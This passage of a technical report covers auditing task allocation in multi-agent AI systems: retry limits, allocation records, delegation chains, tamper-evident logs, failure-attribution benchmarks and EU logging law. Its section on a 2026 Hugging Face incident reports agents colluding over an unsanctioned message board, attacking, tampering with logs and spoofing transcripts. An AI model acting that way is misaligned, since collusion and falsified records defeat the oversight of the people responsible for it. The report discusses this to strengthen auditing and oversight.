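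0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × (1 − *r*) × 0.95.

| Failures that the retry repeats | Success of one subtask | Success of all eight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 91% |
| A quarter | 97.9% | 84% |
| Half | 96.9% | 78% |
| All | 95.0% | 66% |

In the last row, the retries use more tokens without fixing anything. However, the check would catch the repeated errors again, so the orchestrator could usually identify the failed subtasks and try something else. About 8% of jobs would still contain a failure that the check had missed, which no retry policy can fix.

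An 80% catch rate is realistic for a good automatic test but optimistic for a review by a model. If a check caught only 57% of failures, about the share of errors that Song's better pair found, the whole job would succeed at most 83% of the time. If it caught 22%, the job would succeed at most 72% of the time.

### Reassigning a failed subtask

Suppose the worker on the billing program reports success, but 12 of the 200 test invoices are wrong. The orchestrator should respond in this order:

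1. **Stop the work.** It stops the worker and any agents the worker has started, and holds back subtasks that depend on the result.
2. **Preserve the state.** It saves the changed files, the test output and the record of tool calls before anyone tidies up. For work on a live system, it also records what has already changed. If the conversion script stops after 4,000 of 10,000 sessions, running it again from the beginning could convert those 4,000 twice.
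3. **Find the cause.** It compares the failure with the specification and the record. If the 12 accounts all pay in a foreign currency, the fault is probably in one part of the code.
4. **Choose what to do next.** The right choice depends on the cause:

| Likely cause | Evidence | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| A temporary fault | The network failed during the test | Retry with the same worker |
| A bad specification | The worker did what the text asked | Correct the text, then start a fresh worker |
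| Lack of skill | The specification is clear, but the worker keeps making the same kind of mistake | Use another model |
| A subtask that is too large or badly divided | The worker finishes some parts but needs changes outside its folder | Split the work again |
| Missing authority, conflicting requirements or damage that is hard to undo | The worker can't continue without a decision | Ask a person |

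A worker that takes over a failed subtask should start from the last version that passed its checks, with the specification and the failed test output. Leaving out the first worker's explanation might be sensible, because the new worker could adopt the same mistaken idea.

The causes aren't always this clear, so the orchestrator needs a limit on retries. Suppose half of all failures are bad luck, so that a retry has a 95% chance, and the other half will recur every time. The first retry has a 47.5% chance of success. If it fails, the chance that the problem is permanent rises to

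0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05) ≈ 95%,

and another identical retry has less than a 5% chance. With these figures, one plain retry is reasonable, but a second is almost certainly a waste.

A sensible default might be to retry once without changes, then try once with a different model or a new division of the work, then hand the subtask to a person. Anthropic recommends a maximum number of attempts, after which the system asks a person or returns its best attempt with a warning. The token limit should cover all attempts together, since a new allowance for each worker would let a hopeless subtask continue indefinitely. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions a catalogue of 63 incidents involving deployed agents, including runaway loops and unlimited retries.

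The first worker also has to lose its permissions before the next one starts. Otherwise, both could change the billing program at once, and after three reassignments four agents would have access to it. The orchestrator should cancel the worker's credentials and any authority it passed on to its own subagents. The new worker then gets permissions based on its task. If the first worker had temporary access to real customer accounts to investigate the 12 invoices, its replacement may need only the saved test output.

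## Recording and auditing who was given what, and why

Suppose the four services have run on the new login library for a month when a customer reports a wrong invoice. The developer wants to know which agent made the mistake and why it was given that work. The workers stopped running weeks ago. If the developer now asks the orchestrator's model why it assigned the work that way, the model can only produce a plausible answer from whatever text it still has. The developer therefore has to rely on what the system stored at the time.

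An auditor, whether the developer or an outsider, has to find out who split the job, which workers the orchestrator considered, what each one claimed, and why one of them got the work. The auditor also needs to know what authority that worker received, what it did, and who accepted the result.

### One complete allocation record

The table shows an invented record for the second attempt at the billing subtask, after worker A got 12 of the 200 test invoices wrong. The last column shows how much of the record would appear in an ordinary activity log, which lists the agents' calls to models and tools.

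| Question | Entry in the allocation record | In an ordinary activity log? |
|---|---|---|
| Who split the job? | The orchestrator, at 9:05, after the developer's request at 9:02. It rejected a split by type of work. | The split, but often not the rejected one |
| What was the subtask? | Version 2 of the specification, which adds a rule for rounding foreign currencies | Yes, if the log keeps full prompts |
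| Which workers did the orchestrator consider? | B, C and D. It excluded A after the failed attempt. | Usually only the winner |
| What did each one claim? | B: 80% chance of success. C: 95%. D declined. | Only if the workers sent their claims as messages |
| What other evidence was there? | On earlier billing work, B had succeeded 17 times out of 20 and C 9 times out of 20. | No |
| Why did B get the work? | Rule: the best past success rate among workers that cost less than $5 | No |
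| What authority did B receive? | Edit `services/billing` on a separate copy from 11:30 to 13:30, with no further handovers. The developer approved this grant. | What B did, but not what it was allowed to do |
| What did B do? | 84 tool calls and changes to six files. The system refused one request to open the payment system. | Yes |
| Who accepted the result? | A test program matched all 200 invoices at 12:50, and the developer approved the merge at 13:10. | The test, but often not the approval |
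| What happened later? | On day 31, a customer reported a wrong refund in a foreign currency. | No |

This record suggests that B was a reasonable choice. The developer can check the 200 test accounts, find that none of them had a refund in a foreign currency, and add such an account to the acceptance test. An activity log would have shown only that B made the edit.

The record is more reliable if an ordinary program writes each entry as the event happens. An orchestrator that records the workers' claims after a failure might leave out the ones that make its choice look bad.

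Logs should also include what each agent read. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs with each agent's full input, its output, its tool calls and a description of the whole system. Given all of this, an automated investigator found the step that caused the failure in 30% of cases, compared with 17% when it had only the agents' outputs. They also judged that a developer couldn't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of the cases in an older collection of output-only logs.

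### Why a stated reason proves little

If a program chose agent B with a fixed rule, the auditor can run the rule again on the stored figures and confirm that it picks B. If a language model made the choice, the log may include a reason it wrote, such as "B has the better record with billing code." That may not be the actual cause, because the model might have written the same sentence if it had picked B for being first in the list.

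An auditor can test the claim by repeating the choice with one thing changed. If the orchestrator picks B in 18 of 20 repeats with the original information and in 17 of 20 after the auditor swaps B's and C's past results, those results had little effect. If it picks B in only 4 of 20 after the auditor reorders the list, the order probably mattered more.

These repeats need the same version of the model and the exact text it read. They also show only how the model tends to choose, so they can't establish what caused a particular choice. If a choice could have serious consequences, it would be better to have the model collect the evidence and a fixed rule make the decision.

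### Following a subtask from agent to agent

When an orchestrator starts a worker and the worker calls another company's agent, each of the three may keep its own log. A trace identifier, which is a random number for the whole job, links these logs. The web standard Trace Context puts this number in a short line added to each request, along with another random number for the step that sent the request. Each agent copies the job number and replaces the step number with its own. An auditor can then collect every entry with the same job number and rebuild the tree of who called whom.

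OpenTelemetry, a widely used open-source standard for logs and traces, has conventions for recording an agent's name, model, tool calls and number of tokens. The 2025 versions had no standard fields for rejected candidates or for the workers' claims, so developers had to add those.

The line that carries a trace identifier is only 55 characters long. The identifier does not prove who sent a request, since any agent can copy it or leave it out. Companies that see the same identifier can also use it to link their records with one another's, which may reveal more about a customer than any single log does.

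### Proving who passed on authority

A signed delegation chain can show where a worker's authority came from. In the login job, the developer signs a grant that lets the orchestrator edit all four services. The orchestrator signs a narrower grant that lets B edit `services/billing` for two hours, and attaches the first grant to it. When B tries to change a file, the system checks that both signatures are valid, that the second grant is no broader than the first, and that neither has expired.

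The chain proves that the holders of particular keys passed on particular permissions. It doesn't prove that B was a good choice, or that the orchestrator was following the developer's wishes rather than an instruction hidden in a web page.

An audit record works only if every agent has its own identity. Ibrahim and Li argue that agents should never impersonate users. If agent B logs in with the developer's password, the log will show that the developer edited the billing program. They also point out that OAuth needs several nested tokens when one agent delegates to another. Their design instead keeps a graph of current delegations. The graph changes as grants expire, so an auditor also needs the graph's history.

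Each link in the chain adds perhaps a few hundred bytes. Privacy can be a bigger problem than size, because an outside agent that receives the whole chain learns who works for whom and what they are allowed to do.

A chain can be valid even if its agents never considered whether the request made sense. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to challenge ambiguous requests or ask a person to confirm them. Recording these questions and objections along with the grants would be useful. If C had warned that the test accounts had no refunds, for example, an auditor would want to know who read the warning.

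### Making changes to a log visible

Someone who can edit a log can hide a mistake. A tamper-evident log makes such edits detectable with hashes, which are short fingerprints that a program calculates from a text. Each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

*h*ₙ = Hash(*h*ₙ₋₁, entry *n*).

If someone changes entry 3, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But a person who controls the whole log could change entry 3 and recalculate everything after it. To guard against this, the system has to regularly send its latest fingerprint somewhere that person doesn't control.

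Qi and colleagues record and audit assignments with a blockchain, a chain of records copied across many computers. Agents sign their messages, including task assignments. The full text of a message can stay in ordinary storage while its fingerprint, a short code computed from the text, goes on the blockchain. The fingerprints form a tree, so proving that one message is among a million takes about 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. A developer with one team of agents could get most of the benefit by sending a fingerprint to an outside service once an hour.

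A tamper-evident log proves that an entry hasn't changed since the system sent off the fingerprint, but it may have been false from the start. In Qi and colleagues' system, for example, agents register their own skills, and a program on the blockchain checks that these match the skills a task requires. The blockchain holds a permanent record that an agent claimed a skill, which is useful evidence if the claim turns out to be false. A tamper-evident log also can't show events nobody recorded.

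Permanent records are a problem when they contain customer data that may need to be deleted. The system can instead keep only a fingerprint (hash) of each text permanently, so the text itself can be deleted later. However, a fingerprint of a six-digit customer number is easy to reverse, because a computer can try all million possibilities almost instantly. To prevent this, the system can add a long random number to each entry before calculating the fingerprint, then delete that number along with the text.

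Full logs need much more space than fingerprints. Suppose a worker takes 100 steps and each adds 500 tokens to its context, for a total of 50,000 tokens, or about 200 kilobytes. If the log stores the complete input again at every step, it grows to about 2.5 million tokens, or 10 megabytes. Storing each piece of text once and referring back to it takes about a fiftieth of that space, so storage is rarely a good reason to leave out inputs. Privacy is a better reason, since a full log of the billing work may contain customers' names and payments. The developer could store such material separately, give fewer readers access to it, and delete it sooner.

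### Tracing a failure to an agent and a step

Even with a good log, someone has to find the mistake. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts labeled the decisive error in each of 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This took them 84 hours in total, and each was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels.

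The researchers then asked language models to do the same. The models named the responsible agent most often when they read the whole log at once (53.5% of the time), and found the exact step most often when they read it one step at a time (14.2%). On the shorter logs, models that read everything at once found the step less often than random guessing would have.

Methods have improved considerably since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first works out which steps used the results of which earlier steps, then traces those links backwards and forwards from suspicious steps. In one of the 184 failures, a team had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a correct table at step 12, another misread it at step 16, and the team gave the wrong count at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the failure.

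*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses records of assignments and handovers to choose which parts of a log a model should read closely. For each step, the method looks up the latest message that assigned work to the agent acting at that step, so the model can compare the agent's actions with its assignment. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents EMFA, which also looks for agents stuck in a loop.

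The table shows some of the best results. Who&When is the collection of 184 failures, and LongRCA Bench is a newer collection of much longer logs.

| Method | Test | Right agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025 | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| CoLFA with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Who&When | 69.6% | 46.2% |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Who&When | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| EMFA with GPT-4o | Who&When, the 58 longer logs | 74.1% | 32.8% |
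| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | Who&When Pro, text only | 85.4% | 80.3% |
| RCTA with DeepSeek-V4-Flash | LongRCA Bench | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| CoLFA with GLM-5.3-Flash | LongRCA Bench | 52.3% | 23.6% |

Better methods account for much of the progress. When GLM-5.2 read the whole log at once, it found the right step in only 17.9% of the Who&When failures. Unlike EMFA, CoLFA also had the correct answer to each Who&When task, which an auditor often won't have.

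The 80.3% is less impressive than it looks. According to *ReCast* (2026), Who&When Pro contains runs that originally succeeded but failed after one error was inserted. This makes the labels very reliable, but a single inserted error is probably easier to find than the several mistakes in an ordinary failure. The logs are also short, averaging 7.5 steps.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to what an auditor of a large job would face. It contains 1,140 ordinary failures with an average of 156 steps. In half of them, at least 48 more steps followed the original mistake. The researchers' own method, RCTA, named the right agent 51.1% of the time, only 10.8 percentage points more often than if it had always named the agent most often at fault in each kind of task.

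These tools are cheap enough to run on every failure. CoLFA used about 22,000 tokens per long log, less than half of what reading the whole log at once required. *BLADE* (2026), which checks how each agent used the information it received, cost an estimated $1.90 for 1,228 logs. But the exact step identified is wrong in about half of short logs and three quarters of long ones, so I would use the results only to decide where a person should look first.

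These diagnoses are more useful when combined across many failures. In the study by Zhang, Yin and colleagues, all three methods correctly identified which agent in one system caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual cases. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's diagnoses into a system that writes instructions for future tasks, and its accuracy rose by 6 to 15 percentage points.

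### When people disagree about who was responsible

Some of the models' answers that were marked wrong may be defensible. When two people independently labelled the same failure in LongRCA Bench, they named the same step only 40.3% of the time and the same agent 66.1% of the time. More than a third of the label pairs were over 20 steps apart. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore proposes a test that allows for several defensible answers.

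Which step gets blamed also depends on the definition used. Suppose a billing worker rounds an amount wrongly and a reviewer approves it. By the definition in Who&When, the worker made the decisive error, because correcting the rounding would have saved the job. Chen and colleagues would blame the reviewer, who was supposed to catch such mistakes, because the job could still have succeeded until the reviewer missed this one. If the worker had followed a wrong rounding rule in the specification, the error under LongRCA Bench's definition would be the orchestrator's instruction.

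All three findings could help a developer, who might want to fix the worker, the review and the specification. Auditors should therefore state which definition they are using before they name an agent in their report.

Naming the agent that made a mistake also doesn't show that the orchestrator was wrong to choose it. B may have been the best candidate and failed anyway. To judge the choice, the auditor has to compare B with the workers that didn't get the subtask, using what the orchestrator knew at the time.

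### How easy each way of assigning is to audit

The way a team assigns work determines how much of the allocation record comes for free.

| Way of assigning | What the system usually has on record | What the developer has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Central, by a fixed rule | The figures, the rule and the result | Where the figures came from |
| Central, by a language model | The assignment and perhaps a comment | The candidates, their claims and the model's full input |
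| Shared list | Which worker claimed each subtask, and when | Which other workers were free and allowed to take it |
| Bidding | The bids, the scoring formula and the winner | The losing bids, if the program discards them, and the results |

Bidding is probably the easiest assignment method to audit, because workers have to state their claims before the work starts and a formula picks the winner. The auditor still can't see why a worker bid as it did, and outside companies may want to keep their prices secret.

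A shared list records exactly who took each subtask, but it may not say much about why. If B took the billing program because B was free first, nobody compared B with C, and the auditor should ask why the list let any free worker take such an important subtask. In Cursor's final design, the planner doesn't know which worker will take a task, so only the program that manages the list can record who took it.

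A choice that is easy to audit can still be a bad one. In Fradkin and Krishnan's small trial, the market left a complete record of the bids but solved fewer tasks than the central router.

### Comparing claims with results over time

Allocation records become more useful as they accumulate, because the developer can compare each worker's stated chances of success with its actual results. The developer has to do this separately for each type of task and each version of the worker. The table continues the example with invented figures.

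| Worker and type of task | Records | Average stated chance | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, simple edits | 60 | 90% | 55 (92%) |
| B, billing code | 20 | 80% | 17 (85%) |
| C, simple edits | 60 | 95% | 57 (95%) |
| C, billing code | 20 | 95% | 9 (45%) |

C estimates its chances of success perfectly on simple edits and very badly on billing code. Pooling its 80 records hides this difference and makes C look mildly overconfident, with a success rate of 82.5% against a stated 95%.

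A simple calculation shows whether a gap could be chance. If a worker states the chances *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and succeeds *k* times, then

*z* = (*k* − Σ*p*ᵢ)/√(Σ*p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)).

The top of the fraction is the number of successes minus the number the worker predicted, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance difference. For C's billing work, assuming it stated 95% each time, the result is (9 − 19)/0.97, or about −10. A result below about −2 or above about 2 deserves attention, so C's claims about billing are clearly wrong. B's result is (17 − 16)/1.8, or about 0.6, which chance could easily produce.

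These records are biased because the orchestrator learns results only for the workers it chose. If it stops giving billing work to C, it will never find out whether C has improved. It could occasionally give C a harmless billing task, or have C repeat a finished one on a separate copy, and record the result in the same way.

The recorded outcome may also need correcting later. B's billing work counted as a success for 30 days, until a customer found the faulty refund. A record that stops at the acceptance test would make every worker look a little better than it is.

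### Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident

All of this assumes that someone assigned the work. In the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, the OpenAI agents were supposed to work in isolation, so there was no orchestrator and nobody had divided the work among them. Investigators had to reconstruct what the agents had done together.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, reports in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents in separate environments used an unsanctioned message board over the seven days that OpenAI had defined as the incident.

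noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives the number of messages as more than 70,000 and says that about 700 agents took part in the attack. If all three investigators had worked eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had to read eight messages a minute to get through them all. An investigation on this scale has to rely on samples, searches or summaries, so it can establish the general pattern much better than the role of each agent.

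The logs were not fully reliable. Greenblatt reports that the agents tried to tamper with logs, and according to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. An auditor therefore needs some records that agents can't write to, such as a log of network traffic on a separate machine. Fingerprints would have helped detect entries that someone changed later, but not entries that were false from the start.

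The investigators also depended on OpenAI, the company they were investigating, which controlled access to the material and could redact the report. The report states that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Redwood Research's edition of the report (2026) covers 26 June to 13 July, which is longer than the incident as OpenAI defined it and so gives a better chance of finding out how the cooperation began.

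An allocation record could have shown each agent's real assignment and permissions. An investigator could then have identified the first action outside those limits, which may be easier than working out what each agent intended. The record wouldn't have listed who did what in the attack, because nobody assigned those tasks.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to go further and establish which models and safeguards were involved, whether agents deceived people or colluded, and whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

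### What the law requires

The most relevant legal duties are in the European Union's AI Act, but they apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. That would generally include a team of agents that screens job applicants, but not normally one that moves a web shop to a new login library.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The system's provider and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period.

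These duties don't apply yet, because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as lifts.

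Article 12 doesn't mention how one agent gives work to another. If the applicant-screening team passed a CV to an unsuitable agent and this led to an unfair rejection, the log might well have to cover the assignment. But the Act doesn't explicitly require the system to record the other agents it considered, their claims or the reason for its choice.

The voluntary standards leave the same gap. Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, organisations decide when their systems should keep event logs, but this must include normal use. The Agent2Agent protocol leaves the choice of agent to the developer.

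Six months may also be too short a time to keep the logs. An applicant could complain after they are gone, and a faulty yearly invoice might appear even later. Keeping everything for longer conflicts with EU data protection law, which forbids companies to keep personal data longer than they need it. A developer could delete the full logs after six months but keep the allocation records, which need little or no personal data about customers.
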